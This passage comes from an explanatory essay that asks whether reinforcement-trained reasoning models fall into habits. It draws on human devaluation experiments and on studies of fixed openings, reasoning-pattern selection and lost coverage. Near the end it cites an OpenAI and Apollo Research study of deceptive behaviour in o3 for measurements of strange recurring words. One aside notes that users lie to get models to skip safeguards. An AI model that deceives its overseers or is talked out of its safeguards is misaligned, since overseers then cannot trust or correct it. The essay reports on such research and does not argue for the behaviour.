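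In the last experiment, five times as much practice left people's sensitivity to a snack's value unchanged. People who trained for one day made about 2,100 key presses on average, and those who trained for three days made about 11,400. Each person then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two snacks. In the one-day group, pressing for that snack fell by 1.1 presses per second and pressing for the other rose by 0.31, a difference of 1.41. In the three-day group, the rates fell by 1.65 and 0.26, a difference of 1.39. The three-day group did agree more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so an action can feel more automatic without becoming less sensitive to its result.

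De Wit and colleagues offer several explanations. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. Healthy people may also form the link between cue and response but easily override it. Even rats stay goal-directed after long training if they could choose between responses while learning. More recent experiments have had some success in inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's phones and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour.

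Neither a long history of reward nor the type of learning is enough to show that a reasoning model's strategy has become a habit. Theorists have often identified habits with model-free learning, which adjusts behaviour to past rewards without a model of what leads to what, and GRPO fits that description. But de Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people's model-free learning was unrelated to their performance on devaluation tests, and the phone-game study even linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour.

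Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig have proposed that habits come from repetition alone, through the strengthening of recently repeated actions (summarized in Schulz and Scheuber, 2026, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*). Reward would then matter only because it gets an action repeated. GRPO doesn't work like this, since an opening that appears in every attempt gets no net credit however often the model uses it. Pretraining is much closer, because it makes frequent phrases more likely whether or not they are useful. The fixed phrases a model brings from pretraining may therefore be habits of this kind.

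### Habits of thought

Levers and pedals test movements, whereas the thesis is about methods of reasoning. The classic evidence that people's methods can become fixed is an experiment that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of its problems: measure out exactly 100 units of water using three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

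$$127-21-3-3=100$$

If the jars are called A, B and C, this is B − A − 2C, and the same formula solves the next few problems. For example, DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists jars of 14, 163 and 25 with a target of 99, and 163 − 14 − 50 = 99. Later, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3, and the target is 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Later still, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, and only the short method works (28 − 3 = 25).

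Luchins thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems each that only the long formula could solve. They then counted how many students used the short method on two problems where both methods worked, and how many solved a problem where only the short method worked.

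| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems where either worked | Solved the problem that needed the short method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

After ten practice problems, none of the students used the short method on both of the problems that allowed a choice, but all of them found it when the long formula failed. They strongly preferred the formula but dropped it when it stopped working. After forty practice problems, more than half could not solve a problem that needed one subtraction. The groups were small, and students who had just done forty problems may also have been tired or bored, but the two columns measure different things. A student who uses the long formula where it works wastes a few seconds, while one who sticks with it where it doesn't work fails to solve the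 problem. Many students also relied on the formula less after it failed once. Of the 81 students, 24 used the short method on both problems before the failure, and 44 did on a similar pair afterwards.

People can also choose their goals by habit. Kool et al. (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of a journalist who covers a different story every day. "Obtain interviews" was a good goal yesterday and will be today, so the journalist can store its value. But reaching the president takes different steps from reaching a dissident, so the journalist has to plan those steps each time.

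Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this idea with a game in which players chose between two of four actions at a time. Two of the actions usually led to a blue state and the other two to a red state, but each had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Suppose that a player chooses action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands on green by chance and wins a reward there. A planner who knows the rules should ignore that reward, since every action is equally likely to lead to green. Yet afterwards players were more likely to choose action 3, the other action that usually leads to blue. They hadn't just performed action 3, so the reward could not have strengthened that movement, but it seems to have strengthened the goal of reaching blue.

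Morris (2022), in *Habits of thought*, extends this finding to the options that come to mind, which also persist after rewards that people know are irrelevant. Morris argues that these habits are useful because they leave only a few promising paths to compare when planning. But when people selected whole sequences of button presses that they had learned as units, they chose only by planning, not by habit. A reasoning template is also a learned sequence, so the human evidence supports habits in what a model aims for or considers more than habits in a whole series of moves.

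### Tests for a reasoning strategy

Food has value to a rat when the rat wants it, but a reasoning model in ordinary use receives no reward because its training is over. The value of a reasoning step therefore has to come from the task in the prompt. For example, if a model ends every solution by recalculating its answer, this step confirms or corrects the number, which is useful as long as the user needs the right number.

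An experimenter could devalue the result by telling the model that the user wants a sample page to judge the layout and will delete all the figures. The experimenter could degrade the contingency by telling the model that the right number still matters, but a calculator will compute it separately and overwrite whatever the model writes. In both cases, the model has enough information to work out that recalculating achieves nothing.

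The experiment also needs a comparison step that is still useful, like the shock to the other wrist. Otherwise a model that simply wrote less of everything would seem sensitive to the value of recalculation. Let $m$ be recalculation, $m'$ a check that the page follows the requested layout, $x$ the original prompt and $d$ the added fact. If $P$ is the proportion of attempts that contain a step, then sensitivity is

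$$D=\big[P(m\mid x)-P(m\mid x,d)\big]-\big[P(m'\mid x)-P(m'\mid x,d)\big]$$

If recalculation falls from 80% of attempts to 20% while the layout check falls from 80% to 75%, $D$ is 55 percentage points and the model has mostly dropped the step that became pointless. If both steps stay near 80%, $D$ is close to zero, as expected of a habit. This is the same calculation that gave 1.41 and 1.39 in the snack experiment.

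A low score is evidence of habit only if the model understood the added fact. De Wit and colleagues asked their students how confident they had been that the disconnected electrode would give no shock. An experimenter can check a language model by asking it, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether recalculating could still make a difference. If the answer is yes, the model may have misread the prompt in the original conversation.

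Habits also depend on cues. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. To look for a similar effect in a language model, an experimenter could present the same sum as an exam question and in a casual message, and also format a question that needs no arithmetic like an exam question. If the model's recalculation depends on the exam format rather than the risk of a mistake, surface features are triggering it.

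A strategy hardens if $D$ falls as training goes on, which researchers can check by comparing copies of a model saved at different stages. An increase in the strategy's frequency isn't enough to show hardening, because a useful strategy should also become more frequent. Conversely, a penalty on length may make a model recalculate less often without making it any better at distinguishing cases where recalculation is useful.

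### Skill, default and habit

A skill can be fast, automatic and the product of long training, but it isn't used when it serves no purpose. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but doesn't do so in a parked car. A reasoning model's long division is a skill if the model skips it when asked only whether a number is even.

A default and a habit both start automatically, but a default stops when there is evidence that it is pointless, while a habit continues anyway. Starting automatically is often sensible, since deciding whether a short check is worthwhile can take as long as the check itself. The water-jar students with ten practice problems were following a default, because they tried the familiar formula first and gave it up when it failed.

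Whether an action is a habit or a sensible default depends on what the agent already knows. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, although he knows that it is closed for renovation. He heads for an open door when he realises his mistake. Walking to the usual door would have been a sensible default if he had not known about the closure, but because he knew, it was a habit.

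In an experiment on a reasoning model, it therefore matters when the model learns that a check is unnecessary. If it learns only halfway through a recalculation that nobody will use the number, having started is no sign of habit. If that fact was in the prompt, it is useful to record both whether the model starts and how far it gets. A model that writes "let me check that", recalls that the figures will be deleted and moves on has wasted a few tokens. If another model writes the same words and then completes the recalculation, its habit includes carrying out the check as well as starting it.

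How long the adjustment lasts is a separate question. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a state that depends on text in the model's context, which disappears in a new conversation, from a lasting state in its parameters. Suppose a user explains that recalculation is pointless and the model stops, but it recalculates again the next day in a new conversation. This doesn't make recalculation a habit, because the model no longer has the explanation. A rat can remember that the pellets made it ill, but a model without a memory file has to learn the relevant fact again in each conversation. To support the strong reading of the thesis, a model would have to keep recalculating even with the fact in its context, and stop only when developers retrained it.

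The water-jar experiment has two possible counterparts in language models, because practice can take place in training or in the prompt. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested practice in the prompt with three older models, including GPT-4o. Some problems had a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, one can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, had none. Seeing problems of one type first did not change the number of steps the models took on the other. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, successful solutions took three steps for both types. With only six problems in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the request for step-by-step work affected the method more than the recent examples did. Later experiments have used altered versions of well-known puzzles to look for methods that became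 fixed in training.

### The certified text

Devaluation gives a clear test with food because a rat has no reason to doubt that it feels sick. A reasoning model's only evidence that a step is pointless is a statement in the prompt. Suppose a model's job is to check documents for errors, and the prompt describes one document as already certified correct. If the model reads it through anyway, this could be a habit, or it could be a sensible precaution in case the certificate is wrong.

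Distrust is reasonable when the expected saving is greater than the cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a certified document contains an error, $q$ the probability that rereading finds it, $L$ the loss if nobody finds it, and $c$ the cost of rereading. Rereading is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

If rereading a document takes two minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and a missed error takes 200 minutes to fix, rereading saves time on average when $p$, the probability that the document contains an error, is above about 1.1%. A checker should reread if they expect one certified document in fifty to contain an error, but not if they expect only one in a thousand.

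To distinguish habit from distrust, an experimenter needs several prompts that vary the certifier's record, the length of the document and the damage an error would do. A checker who rereads out of distrust should reread less often when the certifier has a better record, and more often when an error would do more damage. If the checker rereads equally often throughout, habit is the more likely explanation.

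Another approach is to make rereading useless even if the certificate is wrong, for example by telling the checker that the document has gone to the printer and nobody can change it. The checker might doubt this statement as well as the certificate, and developers may have had good reason to train it to doubt such claims, since users sometimes lie to get a model to skip a safeguard. A tool that lets the model confirm that it can no longer edit the document would provide stronger evidence.

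Even reasonable distrust can be cached. A model may have learned to reread because certificates in its training were often wrong, without estimating how reliable the present one is. Its distrust is a default if it stops rereading when it gets good evidence that this certifier is reliable, and a habit if no evidence changes what it does.

### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber, who are psychiatric researchers, want to know when a machine can help explain compulsive behaviour in people. They have proposed, but not run, a devaluation experiment on an agent built from a language model. In one human study, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned as well as healthy people which responses earned rewards, but knew less about which reward each response earned. When told that some rewards were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more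 often than healthy people did.

The two main explanations are that patients may have weak goal-directed control, and so make too little use of what they know about which actions lead to which outcomes, or that they may have unusually strong habits. Either would make patients keep responding after devaluation, so the basic test cannot separate them. De Wit and colleagues interpreted their five failures to induce habits as favouring weak goal-directed control, because extra practice had not made healthy people less sensitive to devaluation.

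In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by reward to respond to cues, with one copy trained briefly and an identical copy trained for much longer. The researchers then devalue one outcome, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test the agent without feedback. They also examine what the agent knows about the outcomes, and intervene in the network to silence the pathway from cue to response. The two explanations predict different results:

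| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which outcome each response earns | Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar insensitivity after brief and long training | Impaired | Sensitivity does not return |
| Excess habit | Insensitivity only after long training | Intact | Sensitivity returns |

The repetition account makes the same predictions here as excess habit, so this experiment would not separate those two.

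The first two tests are weaker for language models than for rats, because a model has read a great deal about habits and could reproduce the expected pattern without having one. Schulz and Scheuber therefore include an untrained copy of the agent that reads a description of the training history. If this copy behaves the same way, the result does not show that training created a habit. They rely most on silencing, because it changes the network but not the text it reads. However, silencing requires finding separate goal-directed and habitual components, which a network may not have.

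With GRPO, the separate phase in the silent form of devaluation would also have to include other outcomes that still earned a reward, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn zero.

The same design could apply to a reasoning step. A model might recalculate pointlessly because it poorly represents what recalculation is for, or because a cue such as a finished sum triggers the step even though the model represents its purpose well. A reminder of the purpose should help more in the first case. Researchers could compare early and late checkpoints from the same training run, ask them what the step is for, and try to suppress the internal activity that links a finished sum to a recalculation.

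Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Only three compared a named explanation with alternatives, and these concerned disorganised speech, depression and learned helplessness, not habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment closer to contingency degradation, though it tested a model's actions and not its reasoning steps. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, navigate small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in all 100 runs.

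Other mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in identical mazes without a key.

By the standard applied to the rats, this result is mixed. In the mazes with a key and no door, the model left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, so it was mostly sensitive to the missing door. In the mazes with two paths, going past the key did not lengthen the route, so a preference for that path could be a harmless default. Arghal and colleagues did not vary the model's training, so its tendency to go for the key may come from reinforcement learning or from the many games and stories in its pretraining text where a key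 is worth picking up.

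## Fixed openings and preferred reasoning patterns

A way of reasoning can become a habit only if training makes the model more likely to use it than the alternatives. To find such patterns, researchers give the same problems to a base model and to a copy trained with outcome rewards, then compare how the two reason and how often they are right. Most of these comparisons use small open models and mathematics problems, because small models take little compute to retrain and a program can grade the answers.

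### Accuracy and coverage

The comparisons rely on two scores. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a problem is right, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the number $c$ that are right, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. A model's benchmark score is the average over all problems.

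Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. With a large $k$, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all given enough tries. Training can improve one and damage the other. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%. If training made it always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, pass@1 would rise to 50% and pass@16 would fall to 50%. A model with rigid ways of reasoning should show some of this pattern, because its attempts at a problem would all use the same approach and fail together.

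### One opening word and 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy they had trained with GRPO. They gave both models the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and sampled 16 responses to each problem from each model. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Training also made the responses much more alike. In 16 responses, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings, measured by the first 300 characters, while the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem". It also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

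To find out which of these changes made the model more accurate, the researchers intervened while the base model was generating text. Their main procedure, RL-Replace, runs both models on the same text and compares their most probable next tokens at each position. If the two tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the procedure uses the trained model's token, and the base model continues from there.

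The two models differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's choices there raised pass@1 to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. These few substitutions also changed the text around them, and the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

The researchers then tried simpler interventions on the base model:

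| Intervention | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| RL-Replace, which also begins with "Alright" | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Forcing the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. Most of this increase came from the particular tokens it chose, since using the base model's top choices at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

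The rule for "Wait" inserted the word whenever the base model wrote a section heading straight after a formula. The researchers had derived this trigger from places where the two models often differed, but the rule cut accuracy by more than half. They suggest that such a heading often marks an ordinary transition, and that forcing a pause there interrupts reasoning that was going well. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. All 282 responses that received six or more insertions under this rule were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word nearly six times per response.

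Both sides can cite these results. All 1,920 responses that RL-Replace produced across 120 problems began with "Alright", which looks like a stored opening.

The later choices look different. In one successful response, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and the trained model's "Wait" led into a reminder not to count anything twice. A rule that inserts the same word regardless of the argument does harm, so the benefit must depend on where the word appears. Reflective words are a small part of what the trained model contributes. On problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements in successful responses were ordinary changes of wording, and opening and pause words made up about 2%.

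However, a choice can depend on context without being recomputed, because a stored mapping can also respond to context. The opening was useful on these problems, and the experiment did not include any on which it was pointless. A fixed opening that raises accuracy could be a sensible default.

### Where an opening gets its effect

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for short openings that improve a base model's reasoning without further training. For Olmo-3-7B, the best was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised pass@1 from 72% to 87%. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from what the model has learned to write after it.

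Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and the probability of opening with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens. After that, their predictions were similar when given the same preceding text.

Olmo's developers have published its training data, so Wang and colleagues could trace the effect to its source. In the data for the later part of pretraining, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this part of the data and repeated the training. When required to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems, while the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2%, almost as many as with "Okay" (38.3%). In a similar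 experiment, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" became as effective as "Think step by step".

The researchers compare this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a bell. A habit also needs a cue, which here is a word the model itself writes. Pretraining created the link between the cue and the behaviour, and reward made the model produce the cue more often. This fits the suggestion that some fixed ways of reasoning form before reinforcement learning. But the experiments did not include anything like a devaluation test.

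The effect of this cue depends on where it appears. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response, accuracy was 69% to 71%. At the start of any of the next four paragraphs, it was 23% to 30%, below the model's 38% without the word. They also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data may contain fewer examples that pair a particular opening with careful reasoning.

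The opening accounts for nearly all of the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiments but only about a third of it in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and training problems, and Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. It is not clear which of these differences matters most.

### Choosing among known methods

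Openings are easy to count, but the thesis is also about which method a model uses. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, treat reasoning as two steps. Given a question $q$, the model first picks a reasoning pattern $r$ and then follows it to an answer. If $a^*$ is the right answer, the model's accuracy is

$$\pi(a^*\mid q)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid q)\;\pi(a^*\mid r,q)$$

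Training can raise a model's success rate by changing how often it uses each pattern or by improving how well it carries them out. Suppose one pattern succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. A model that uses them equally often is right 60% of the time. If it uses the better pattern nine times in ten, it is right 76% of the time, although it has not improved at either.

To separate the two effects, the researchers sorted models' solutions into patterns, such as checking after every inequality or only once at the end. They then gave models with and without reinforcement learning the beginning of a solution that followed a particular pattern, and recorded how often each model finished correctly. The tasks were long sums, harder mathematics problems and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training shifted the models towards the patterns that succeeded most often,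 but sometimes hardly changed each pattern's success rate, most clearly in Countdown.

In their simplified mathematical model, training converges on the pattern with the highest success rate. This is harmless if the same pattern is best for every problem. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, argue that many professional tasks can be solved with one pattern throughout. For example, to decide whether two figures in a company's annual report refer to the same fact, one can always find each figure, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, and compare. The researchers first trained a model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. Its performance hardly suffered when they corrupted 25% of the examples but kept the pattern. The model needed to learn a fixed procedure that it could apply to different facts.

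Competition mathematics has no such universal procedure, so a good model has to match the method to the problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach this. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers return to 0 after 10, with made-up labels so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could not rely on what it had already learned.

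Some problems asked for a direct calculation, such as 7 plus 3, plus 10, times 4, which gives 3 in this system. Others asked for an unknown starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 gives 3, for instance, the starting number was 10. Direct calculations are easier to do forwards, and unknown numbers are easier to find by working backwards from the result. The researchers taught models one method or both from worked examples. The examples that used both methods assigned one to each problem at random. They then trained the models with GRPO on longer problems and tested them on new problems of the same length:

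| Methods in the worked examples | Problem | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | Direct calculation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forwards only | Unknown number | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only | Direct calculation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backwards only | Unknown number | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Direct calculation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Unknown number | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The models that started with both methods learned to use the appropriate one for each type of problem, mostly within the first 40 training steps. The models that started with only one method did not learn the other, though the backwards model became much better at its method.

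When the researchers raised the share of direct calculations to 90% of the training problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. A pattern can therefore become much more common just because the training problems call for it. Accuracy stayed close to perfect, so the model had not become stuck on the common method.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the thesis, in which training leaves one routine for everything, but weaker evidence of fresh planning. The wording of each problem reveals its type, so the model could have stored a rule such as "if there is an unknown, work backwards". A problem that mentions an unknown but is easier to solve forwards would show whether the model compares the methods or only recognises the wording. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which training settled on a single output format, which was not always the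 best one.

A model also has to decide what to do next while solving a problem. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowing how to take a reasoning step from knowing when to take it. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down another network's internal activity into recurring components, to sort reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it reason in that way.

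They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the hybrid uses that model's internal activity to determine which kind of step comes next, then makes the corresponding change in the base model. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered on average 76% of the trained models' gain over their base models on three sets of mathematics problems, while changing only about 5% to 12% of tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. On the harder MATH-500, it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, well below the trained model's 95.8%.

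When the researchers chose the kind of step at random in two of the models, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Timing and choice of step therefore matter, as they did for "Wait". Hybrids for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, recovered only 11% of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones, though they accept that their method may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

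A model that has learned when to check its work or start again is still following a cached policy. These results do not show whether that policy responds to the facts that make a step useful or to features that merely accompanied useful steps in training.

### Choices that follow irrelevant cues

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied choices that the training examples did not explain. In their simplest task, the solver gets a series of variable definitions, such as n = 10, m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and must find the value of one variable. The definitions form two chains from the same starting point, and only one leads to the target variable. A solver can find the right chain by tracing the definitions back from the target, but the worked examples started along it without explaining the choice.

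As models trained on these examples, pass@1 rose, but pass@k for larger $k$ first rose and then fell. The models became very confident about which chain to follow without learning to tell which one led to the target. They were as confident when wrong as when right, and reordering the definitions could make a model switch chains, although the order doesn't affect the answer.

When the worked examples began with a sentence listing the variables that the target depends on, pass@32 stayed close to 100%. The model wrote out the facts that determine the right choice before making it, as it should under the recomputation claim. Most of the study used supervised training on examples, but the researchers also ran GRPO on models that had briefly trained on each kind of solution. Coverage again shrank in models trained on forward solutions without explanations, but not in those trained on solutions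 that avoided the choice by working backwards from the target.

The researchers found a similar weakness in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, where the first word often determined how the model reasoned. They asked one of these models to add 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. When the model chose its own first word, it worked straight through and answered 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it checked its work by another method and gave the right answer, 146.

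On easy questions, starting with "Okay" could make a model's answer worse. Another of the models correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it had to begin with "The", but when it had to begin with "Okay", it went back and forth at length and settled on Thessaloniki. By default, the models tended to reason directly about unfamiliar arithmetic, which needed care, and at length about capitals, which did not. This is close to what the strong reading of the thesis predicts. But these models had learned to reason by imitation, and Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that imitation and reinforcement learning have different effects.

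The unused ways of reasoning had not disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues made other small models begin with a word chosen at random from the eight most probable, and this recovered much of the lost coverage. Early in training, it also worked better than sampling every word more randomly. After one pass through the data, a small Qwen model had a pass@8 of 73% with varied first words and 62% with more random sampling throughout, though the difference almost vanished later.

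Larger-scale evidence suggests that models fall back on defaults when a task does not make clear which method to use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* examined 171,485 chains of thought from 17 models and found that the models used a fairly wide range of reasoning moves on well-defined problems. On moral dilemmas and open-ended cases, they mostly went step by step from the given facts, whereas successful solutions more often worked back from the goal or reframed the problem. Prompts that prescribed a better structure helped the stronger models, so those models could use other approaches but did not choose them unprompted. The comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning caused the narrowing.

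### Does training add abilities or select among them?

Much of this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning selects among things a base model can already do. An influential argument for that view comes from pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models beat their base models on a single attempt but could lose this advantage over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-4B:

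| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| RL-Replace | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the base model solved as many problems as the trained one. If training had added major new abilities, one might expect the trained model to stay ahead. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model may sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning in 256 attempts, and pass@k counts that as a success.

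RL-Replace kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy on single attempts and solved more problems than the trained model when each had many attempts. The trained model's useful choices therefore do not require it to be as uniform as it is. Some of the narrowing may be a by-product of training that contributes little to accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the loss of variety caused the trained model's lower coverage.

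The main evidence that training adds abilities comes from tasks that require a model to combine skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tests this with made-up functions that transform strings of letters. Once a model had learned two functions separately, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the result of the other, in combinations it had not seen. It could then handle chains of more than two functions, which were longer than any it had trained on. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not have these effects.

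Similar results hold for mathematics problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by joining two others, so that solving the second part required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models as they learned Countdown. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with structures they had not seen. Calculations that split evenly in two came early, while certain long, lopsided ones remained difficult.

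By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had learned two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new kind of strategy. This may be because the models had practised each skill alone, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded theirs for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks.

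Krishnamurthy and colleagues got results that fit less neatly when they rewarded models for solving chains of three to five arithmetic problems. Models that had already seen two-part chains improved a great deal. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve, possibly because they almost never completed a chain, which would have left GRPO with nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' two-part chains may have been short enough for models to solve occasionally.

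Training would still have stored any newly learned way of combining skills, so this dispute does not settle whether reasoning strategies are cached. It matters when no familiar method fits a problem. A model that can only select among known methods then has to use an unsuitable one, while a model that has learned to combine them may be able to build a suitable one.

The negative results also come from fairly modest training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for only two or three hours per run. They cite *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), as a case where continued training on difficult problems does appear to produce new reasoning abilities, and say that how this happens is perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

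## Recurring words with no evident function

Forcing a base model to begin with "Alright" made it more accurate, so that opening could be a sensible default. Some reasoning models also use words with no obvious benefit. The best-known example is o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Much of its reasoning is in clipped but readable English, but parts are full of words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade", which fit neither the grammar nor the problem. One published passage contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few such words more than ten times.

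### How common the words are

The main measurements come from a 2025 study of deceptive behaviour in AI models by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) explains the method, which compares each word's frequency in the model's reasoning with its frequency in general web text. According to *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in ordinary text when o3 worked on science questions, and 6,943 times as often in tests of whether o3 behaves as its developers intend. The OpenAI and Apollo study's highest figure for "overshadow" was about 60,000 times its frequency in ordinary text.

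These ratios show how unusual the words are, but not how much of the text they make up. If a word appears once per ten million words of ordinary text, a ratio of 8,344 means it appears about once per 1,200 words of reasoning. A few passages of runaway repetition could also account for much of a word's total. In an informal count of one published set of o3's reasoning, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in the same four-word string, "they parted disclaim marinade".

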